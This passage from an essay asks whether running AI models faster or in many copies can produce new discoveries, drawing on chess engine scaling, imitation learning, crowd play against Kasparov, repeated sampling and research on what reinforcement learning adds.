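Genewein and colleagues call one possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. A language model learns from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause, and it becomes very good at absorbing and recombining them. But forming a basic concept that nobody has written down requires starting from the physical world, and Lerchner argues that computation cannot do this without an agent that has experiences. If Lerchner is right, a model can surpass people in speed and memory but still be limited to concepts that people have already formed.

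Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That seems right, but no person of the time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they built most of the missing concepts along the way, so a fair comparison would have to give the model centuries of work too.

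Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that a large number of language models sealed off from people would ever build a science. People did build one, starting without writing or mathematics and with no earlier scientists to imitate. He attributes much of the difference to learning. A person who masters a new idea can use it from then on without effort, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it discovers has to go into its notes. Hassabis likewise says that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because what it looks up during a session does not change the model.

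Good notes can make up for some of this, but a physicist remembers what energy is without rereading a textbook. After a few hundred years, the sealed-off models would be reading notes that relied on concepts that training had never built into their weights. Running the models faster would get them to that point sooner but wouldn't help them past it. If they could train new models on their notes, the problem might disappear, and the group would resemble the company that keeps its copies' best work and trains the next model on it.

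The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on people's discoveries but do not make new ones. In one experiment, they asked how to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a stove, a teapot with a round base, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. The models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but worse than young children at choosing the teapot. Those models are now old, and repeating the question would prove little because newer models may have been trained on the paper.

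*LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as its main example. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes between deduction, which applies a rule to a case, induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. In his view, Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction because there were too few observations to generalise from. Nor could he have deduced his starting assumptions, because he deduced the rest of the theory from them. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive work if given those assumptions.

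An experiment at MIT shows how a model can make good predictions without finding the law behind them. Researchers led by Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all were wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that people have often gone from making good predictions to understanding how the world works. He says the team asked only whether AI had done so yet, not whether it could.

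If models can only recombine concepts, more copies produce more combinations. Suppose a field has a million ideas and a copy needs a minute to judge whether two of them fit together. There are about 500 billion pairs, so a million copies could check them all in just under a year. At the same rate, checking every set of three ideas would take them more than 300,000 years. They would have to know which combinations to ignore, which takes some of the judgement that Einstein had. And if a discovery needs an idea that is not among the million, checking every combination will not produce it.

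### Recombination, reward and large groups

Much human discovery may also consist of recombination. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) traces research on this possibility to Don Swanson, an information scientist who showed in 1986 that combining published findings could anticipate later discoveries. Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Other papers, which did not cite them, reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial supported this. Thousands of copies that had read all the medical literature could look for such connections at the same time.

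Some of Einstein's work also fits this description. He got stuck because he did not know the mathematics of curved spaces, and in 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it. A model that had read both the physics and the mathematics might have made the connection much sooner. The decision to treat gravity as geometry in the first place is harder to describe as recombination. If it counts because it joined two existing ideas, then almost any discovery would count, and we could no longer use the claim that models can only recombine to identify what they cannot do.

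A recent result in mathematics also makes it harder to draw a sharp line between recombining ideas and forming new ones. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan doubts that current models can infer general laws from sparse data, but he told reporters that this was a real conceptual advance. He thought the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He also pointed out that the AI had combined ideas already in the literature, and he did not think the advance was comparable to Einstein's leap.

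Another reply is that "imitative" no longer describes current models very well. Genewein and colleagues write that in the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing as pre-training, and then more. These stages often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, in which a model can learn a method that appears in no human text if the method scores well. Even a model trained only to imitate can surpass the people it imitates, since chess models can beat the players whose games they learned from. Genewein and colleagues also mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two DeepMind systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them. Both found new mathematical constructions and algorithms that went beyond the language model's training data.

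How far this overcomes the abstraction barrier depends on where the rewards come from. Training can only strengthen behaviour the model shows at least occasionally, so it cannot reinforce a concept the model never produces. People also design most of the tasks, directly or indirectly, using concepts they already have. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming the barrier may require a larger change towards systems that learn by interacting with the world and form concepts from raw sensor data.

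Human-level AIs run faster or in many copies would often have to wait for observations, because a new physical concept is useful only if it leads to better predictions. Einstein's final prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight was not tested until the solar eclipse of 1919. But sometimes the observations already exist, as with the measurements of Mercury's orbit that supported his theory.

The DeepMind authors judge superintelligence by results, so they think a large group of models could reach it even if no single model ever crossed the abstraction barrier. Copies that all lack a concept do not gain it by talking to one another, but researchers solve many problems in engineering, medicine and mathematics with existing concepts. The same group could still fail the 1911 test, which physicists of the time passed in four years.

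Groups may also be able to form concepts that their members could not form alone, as human societies seem to have done. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of AI agents today benefit mostly from working in parallel, because their specialisation often amounts to no more than giving the same model different instructions. It is an open question whether copies of one model can become different enough to gain more than that.

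### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the simplest cases against imitative models in a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He pointed out that language models had memorised a vast amount of human knowledge, yet he knew of no new connection between facts that had led one of them to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice all sorts of things, such as that a treatment for one disease might work for another. His puzzle was about recombining known facts, which models were supposed to be good at.

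In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, from school competitions to results such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

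Those results are a better answer to Patel's old question than to Hassabis's. Models now make discoveries, many of which connect ideas that people had already published. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because a copy can use a proof checker to find out at once whether it has succeeded. AI research is partly similar, since a researcher can often test a new training method by running it and measuring the result. Patel could therefore be right about AI research even if no model trained on the text of 1911 would have thought of curved spacetime.

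## Chess played with more time, averaged copies and crowds

Every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so each attempt has a clear result, as it does with a proof checker in mathematics. Chess also has Elo ratings, which estimate players' strength from past results, so we can compare the effects of extra time, extra copies and extra skill in the same unit. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should average $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, so a 100-point lead means a score of about 64%.

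### More thinking time

A chess engine is a program that plays by searching. It tries out moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that does best against the strongest replies. On a faster computer, the same program examines more positions before each move.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of this with Stockfish 8, a version of a leading free engine. The engine played a copy of itself that had half as much thinking time. That copy then played another with half its own time, and so on through twelve halvings. The table shows every second step.

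| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain from four times the search |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 536 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 363 |
| 273,100 | 3,030 | 228 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 175 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 63 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 34 |

A strong club player is rated about 1,900, and the best human players reach a little over 2,800. Speed alone therefore took one program from club level to far beyond any person. The gains shrank steadily, from 335 points for the first doubling to 14 for the last. These figures are rough, partly because some doublings were tested over only 100 games. Matches between versions of the same engine also tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowest version was probably better than its rating.

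The gains shrink partly because looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, and partly because no engine can do better than perfect play, and strong engines often draw. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by Stockfish's developers, includes a 1,000-game match in which one side had a minute per game and the other had eight times as long. The side with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 rating points, or about 73 per doubling of time. When the side with less time had ten seconds per game, the developers' results imply about 130 points per doubling.

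The developers also tried eight processor cores instead of eight times the thinking time. This gained 179 points in the one-minute games, 82% of the gain from extra time. The cores work on a single search and share a memory of the positions they have already examined. Splitting the work among more cores wastes more of it, but the waste shrinks in longer games. The developers extrapolate from short games that more than 300 cores could be at least 80% efficient at the pace of computer-chess championships. Eight separate engines that voted on each move would gain much less, because identical programs with the same time would usually choose the same move.

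### Better programs on slower machines

Another way to measure the value of speed is to run an old program on a modern computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with Rebel 6.0, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Such a lopsided result doesn't show how large the difference is, so the next test compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster between those years. With eight times as much computing, the old version gained 189 rating points, which closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on whose ratings one uses. It needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new version.

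Processors doubled in speed three times in eight years, or once every 2.7 years, so a factor of 32, which is five doublings, would take about 13 years. Eight years of better programming therefore improved play as much as about 13 years of faster chips would have. With both improvements, a 2021 player had the equivalent of the 2013 program running on a machine 256 times as fast as a 2013 computer. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the ratio could be different in longer ones.

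Calculating the equivalent speed-up from published ratings is easier but unreliable. If three doublings are worth 189 points, each is worth 63. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent list, which would mean six doublings, or a 64-fold speed-up, but 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests, which would mean ten doublings, or a thousandfold speed-up. The direct matches gave a 32-fold speed-up. The Stockfish team warns that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

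The reverse experiment, running a modern program on an old machine, shows how much weak methods held back chess computers of the 1990s. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. *Measuring hardware overhang* attributes its strength to this computing power, since its algorithms were simple by today's standards. According to the table above, Stockfish 8 needs to examine only about 70,000 positions per move to reach a rating like Kasparov's, though human and computer ratings come from different pools. A home computer from 1997 could have done that, but the programs people actually ran on home computers did not catch up with Kasparov until about 2006.

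How much extra time a weaker program needs to match a stronger one also depends on how long the games are. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In one-minute games, the developers estimate that it needs about 16 times as long. That estimate is partly an extrapolation, because they gave Stockfish 14 at most eight times as long, and it was still behind. If other kinds of thinking work this way, a speed-up that lets an older AI model match a newer one on an hour's work may not be enough on a month's work.

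Better methods are still raising the level of play. The Stockfish team reports that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which even on old or low-end hardware was already stronger than any human.

### Averaging many weak players

A model that only imitates human moves cannot use extra time, because it does not search. On faster hardware, it would play the same moves sooner. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed how such a model can still beat the players it learned from. They trained small language models, called ChessFormers, to predict the next move from written records of games on the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them the board.

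Three chess models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Against Stockfish, the first two both performed at a rating of around 1,500, while the third did not surpass the best players it learned from.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely options. If the model gives move $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with a probability proportional to

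$$p_i^{1/\tau}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players in its training data. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between six mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it plays the best move every time, because only 10% of players make any one mistake. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that without low temperature, the model cannot beat the best player it learned from if all the players face the same positions equally often, because it only reproduces their average. They also show that the model can beat a single player it learned from if that player's mistakes are random, because it learns what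 the player usually does and leaves out the slips.

The vote matters most in a few positions where a blunder would be costly. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

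The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed to improve. Random errors may account for the difference between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but they don't fully account for the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. In positions common enough to compare, players in the third model's data chose less varied moves. This fits the explanation, but three models are little evidence, and the comparison leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique.

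Running copies of the model could produce the same vote. In the example above, a hundred copies at a temperature of 1 would nearly always give the most votes to the best move. A hundred thousand copies would choose the same move, so adding copies stops helping once the result of the vote is stable. Voting among a language model's answers works the same way. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

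### Later work on imitation

An imitative model can also combine what different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The errors cancelled out, as they do in chess. In another test, groups of experts shared misconceptions, so a simple vote could fail. The model still became almost perfect if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, because it had effectively learned which experts to rely on for each subject.

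A harder test required combining facts from two experts. For instance, one expert might know the town where a person was born and another might know which country that town is in, while no expert knew the person's country of birth. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. The correct answers were new knowledge in a modest sense, since no expert had them, but both facts needed for each answer were already in the training data. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

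Weak play can also hide knowledge that a model has. Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts what a person with a given rating would play, including mistakes. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever rating the model was imitating.

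Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, about 8% of the model, to play the best move. In the lowest rating band, the model's success rate rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions not used in this retraining. This complicates tests of speed and copying. If many copies solve a problem that one copy failed, the single copy may have been capable of solving it but imitated someone who would have failed. The result does not show that Maia-2 can surpass its training data, because that data also included strong players' games and the model could already solve these positions at its highest setting.

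Imitating the best players also has limits. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that beat the ChessFormer by 363 points, which is unsurprising because that ChessFormer was trained only on players rated up to 1,500. The developers also fine-tuned 14 versions of their model, each on the moves of one top player, past or present. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but none became more than 40 points stronger or weaker than the model they started from. Learning to predict a grandmaster's moves apparently did not teach the models to do the calculation behind them.

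### The World team against Kasparov

In 1999, Kasparov played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they played the move with the most votes. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted this way. To avoid another rout, the organisers allowed a day per move, set up a discussion forum, and recruited four teenage experts to recommend moves.

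One of them, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, became the team's organiser. On move 10, she found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She persuaded another of the official analysts to back it, and it won 53% of the vote. From then on, she kept a shared tree of possible continuations, adding the forum's suggestions and refutations. Participants could see what others had already examined, so they wasted less effort repeating that work. Stronger players, including the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending her their ideas, and many amateurs checked lines with chess programs.

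The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from move 10 to move 50, sometimes against all three of the other official analysts. Unlike in the ChessFormers' vote, most voters were choosing whose analysis to trust, much as Abreu and colleagues' model learned which expert to follow. Voting did stop some individual errors. On move 46, for example, the majority overruled the 9% who chose a move that would have lost at once.

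Computers later proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. Four moves later, Krush and others on the forum recommended a pawn sacrifice that lost by force. The other three analysts had suggested moves that would have held the draw, but the crowd followed Krush. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The crowd came much closer to a draw than its average member could have, but we can't infer from the result what 50,000 ordinary players can do, because they had grandmasters, chess programs and a whole day for each move. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading their forum. We can't separate these effects using a single game, though Karpov's easy win suggests that voting alone was not enough.

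### Chess and open-ended work

The rules of chess never change, so an engine can test an idea quickly and without error by playing it out in its own search. A researcher who wonders whether a drug will work has to wait for a trial. Writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests is more like chess than like drug research.

Even in a game with exact rules, a model may struggle when a familiar strategy no longer works. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a model trained on ordinary chess made legal moves in unfamiliar settings but struggled with long-term planning and new strategies, for example in Horde, a variant in which one side has only pawns.

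Given enough time, a chess engine could in principle find perfect play by searching every line. If the abstraction barrier exists, some of physics would stay beyond a human-level model, however long it ran.

The shrinking gains from speed in chess may not carry over to research either, because they come partly from the limit of perfect play, and research has no known limit of that kind. Genewein and colleagues leave open how AI abilities will grow as computing power and efficiency increase exponentially. If returns diminish as they do in chess, abilities may grow only linearly, but if abilities rise in proportion to computing, they would grow exponentially too.

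Voting also works unusually well in chess because a typical position has only a few dozen legal moves, so many players choose the same one. Research plans are hardly ever identical, so someone would have to judge which plans amount to the same idea before counting votes, or judge the plans directly.

Krush's shared tree is easier to imitate, since any large group needs to record what its members have tried and why it failed. But the World team also had a few members who were much stronger than the rest. Copies of one model have the same underlying ability, so a group of them cannot improve by identifying its strongest members, though it can still improve by finding and checking the best analysis they produce.

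## One language model sampled thousands of times

Identical copies of a model can all attempt the same problem in the hope that one succeeds, even though the group has no strongest member to follow. In the simplest arrangement, called repeated sampling, an operator gives every copy the same question and the copies never communicate. Their answers differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves.

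If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 4,600. If its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. But a rate of zero is hard to tell from a very low one. After 1,000 straight failures, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and at 0.3%, another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

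### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems language models solve when given up to 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The actual figure was much lower because the model had some chance of solving a few problems and almost no chance of solving the rest.

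Eight models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Yet a Pythia model with 160 million weights solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final answer.

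For several models, coverage rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. Models from the same family had curves of the same shape, so a weaker model needed roughly a constant multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. To that extent, extra copies can make up for lower ability, sometimes at lower cost. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with a single attempt at each, for $51. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model fixed 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

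The best balance between model size and number of attempts depends on the task. With the same amount of computing, many attempts by the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 solved more mathematics problems than fewer attempts by the 70-billion-weight version. On competitive programming, the larger model nearly always solved more problems for the same computing.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

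Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user who doesn't know the answer still has to identify the correct attempt. In programming, tests can check each attempt. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can do so, as in the large mathematics runs of 2026. Neither method is available for an ordinary mathematics question with a numerical answer.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting a final answer from the model's attempts: the most common answer, the answer that a second model (a reward model) scored highest, and a mixture of the two. As they went from 100 attempts to 10,000 with the smaller Llama, coverage, the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best method selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

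As in chess, more votes stop helping once the most common answer is clear, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 8% of the time. Extra copies then make the result worse. With 20 votes, the right answer sometimes wins by luck, but with 10,000 it gets about 500 votes to the wrong answer's 800 and almost never wins.

A better judge could pick out more of the correct answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school-level problems and found that more than 90% of it was sound, even on problems the model usually got wrong. The good attempts therefore differed from the bad ones in ways a careful reader could see.

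When correct answers are rare, a checker that is rarely wrong can still accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 0.1% of the time and the tests accept 1% of its faulty programs. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and about 1,000 faulty ones pass, so a program that passes has about a 9% chance of being correct. Making ten times as many attempts produces ten times as many of both, so the chance stays at about 9%.

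Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that imperfect tests limit accuracy however much computing is used. On two standard sets of short programming tasks, the programs that passed the tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. A weak model therefore could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it made. When wrong answers that passed the tests were assumed to do harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

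Wrong reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found a gap between the two scores at every number of attempts, with a larger gap on harder problems. The results from thousands of copies are therefore less trustworthy on harder problems, which are the ones people most want to use many copies for.

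Tests can also reject correct answers. In the programming set that Brown and colleagues used, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one known correct solution. With 10,000 attempts at each school-level problem, the larger Llama model failed to solve only one, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

### Whether reward-based training adds abilities

Coverage became central to an argument about reinforcement learning. A base model is one that has gone through pre-training but not reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model solves many more of them at the first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained model has learned to solve new problems or only solves the same ones more often.

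They compared open models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. In another run, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

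If this holds generally, reward-based training has much the same effect as making copies. It lets a model find in one attempt what the base model would need hundreds of attempts to find, but adds few solutions beyond those. Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model had higher coverage than its base at every number of attempts, because the stronger model had supplied solutions that the weaker one lacked.

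The usual training method makes such a limit plausible. The model attempts a problem several times, and the procedure scores each attempt against the group's average. If every attempt fails, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Groups often contain only eight or sixteen attempts, so when a problem has a 0.1% success rate, every attempt almost always fails. The model also becomes more likely to repeat whatever has worked on other problems, and rare approaches can disappear.

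Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the comparison overstated the base models' ability. They argued that base models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts give them more chances to do so. They therefore counted a problem as solved only if another model judged the reasoning to be right as well. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

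This reply probably explains part of the effect in mathematics, but it is less convincing as a full explanation. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Wen and colleagues also used a fairly small model as their judge, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand.

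Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that training may add no new knowledge but argue that it still adds abilities. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets all five right in 0.24% of attempts, assuming that errors in different steps are independent. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all five right in 17% of attempts. The researchers trained models only on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

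The same arithmetic gives the number of independent attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one complete solution:

| Steps in the problem | 30% right per step | 70% right per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 25 |
| 20 | 130 billion | 5,800 |

An operator could replace the training with 1,900 copies for a task of five steps, but a task of twenty steps would take more copies than anyone could afford. Training that only makes existing steps more reliable can therefore greatly extend what a model can do in practice without changing what it can do in principle. Much of the dispute is about which of these to call an ability.

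Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that both sides could be right. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic puzzles with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on puzzles of familiar length raised first-attempt success but not coverage (the share of puzzles solved at least once) at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, did raise coverage, even on puzzles with 15 to 20 operations that the base models almost never solved. Training on very hard puzzles from the start worked less well. Earlier studies that found no gain had mostly used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pre-training already covers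 heavily.

These puzzles still needed only longer combinations of operations the models already knew. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to versions of the puzzles with a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if about 1% of the pre-training data came from that setting, but not if 0.1% or less did. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reports a similar view as the current consensus, namely that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

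### Evidence from 2026

Later experiments have mostly supported the narrower reading. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Each method suits a different type of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that knew both methods had learned when to use each and got at least 95% right. Models that knew only one levelled off at 50–60% and did not invent the other, although it was simple. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that training strengthened skills that models practised separately but did not lead them to new strategies.

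Larger models might explore better. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a base model with a trillion weights and trained it without worked solutions by people. Coverage at 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then stopped rising, while first-attempt success kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer one of sharpening, and they think a proof technique missing from the pre-training data will stay missing. Still, the early rise is a gain over the base model at a very large number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues had not seen in smaller models.

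Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the earlier versions they started from, which had already learned to reason at length from stronger models' examples. Problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang repeated the attempts or read the solutions. Most of the improvement came from giving an answer before running out of tokens, or from making fewer mistakes.

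Small changes can produce such an improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but replaced its token wherever the trained model preferred a different one. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90% of the training gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. One word seems unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain probably came from knowledge the base model already had.

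A little outside help can raise the limit. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked twenty problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and had a teacher model write solutions. The model was trained on these solutions before reinforcement learning. Across five models, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Sixty worked solutions were apparently enough to give the later training some correct attempts to reinforce.

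All this is good evidence that running more copies of a model and rewarding the successful ones does not, on its own, readily produce new methods. It is weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because nearly all these experiments, apart from the one with the trillion-weight model, used models with at most 32 billion weights and problems that take minutes. Leading companies spend far more computing on reinforcement learning and can keep moving to harder problems as the model improves. Even if each round extends coverage only slightly, many rounds together could extend it a lot.

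### Why a thousand copies are worth less than a thousand

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each estimate how long a project will take, and someone averages the answers. Each estimate's error comes partly from the model's general outlook, which every copy shares, and partly from chance. Averaging cancels most of the chance error but leaves the shared error unchanged.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each error (a measure of its typical size), the average of $N$ estimates has the variance

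$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The average of $n$ fully independent estimates has the variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, $n$ is about 9 for 100 copies and about 10 for 1,000 copies (1,000 divided by 100.9). It would still be about 10 for a million copies, because $n$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise $n$ for 1,000 copies to nearly 20. Past the first hundred copies or so, an operator gains much more by making the copies different than by adding more of them.

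The formula applies to averages. A search with a reliable verifier is less vulnerable to shared mistakes, because one correct attempt is enough, even an unusual one. It is limited instead by repeated ideas. If a model picks at random from 200 equally likely approaches, a hundred copies will try about 79 different ones and a thousand will try nearly all 200. After that, nearly every further copy repeats an approach already tried. Real models strongly prefer some approaches to others, so they start repeating themselves sooner.

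Reward-based training seems to make this worse. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 16 solutions by the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Identical openings can still lead to different solutions, but the trained model also covered fewer problems in 256 attempts than the mixture of the two models did (61.4% against 67.5%). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-weight model's first-attempt success rose by 2.1 points after such training, while its coverage at 64 attempts fell by 3.4 points.

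Yue and colleagues increased the randomness (temperature) of a trained model's sampling until its choices were as varied as the base model's, but it still covered fewer problems. Someone running a base model may also gain few new solutions by adding models trained from it, since the trained models solved almost nothing that their base models could not.

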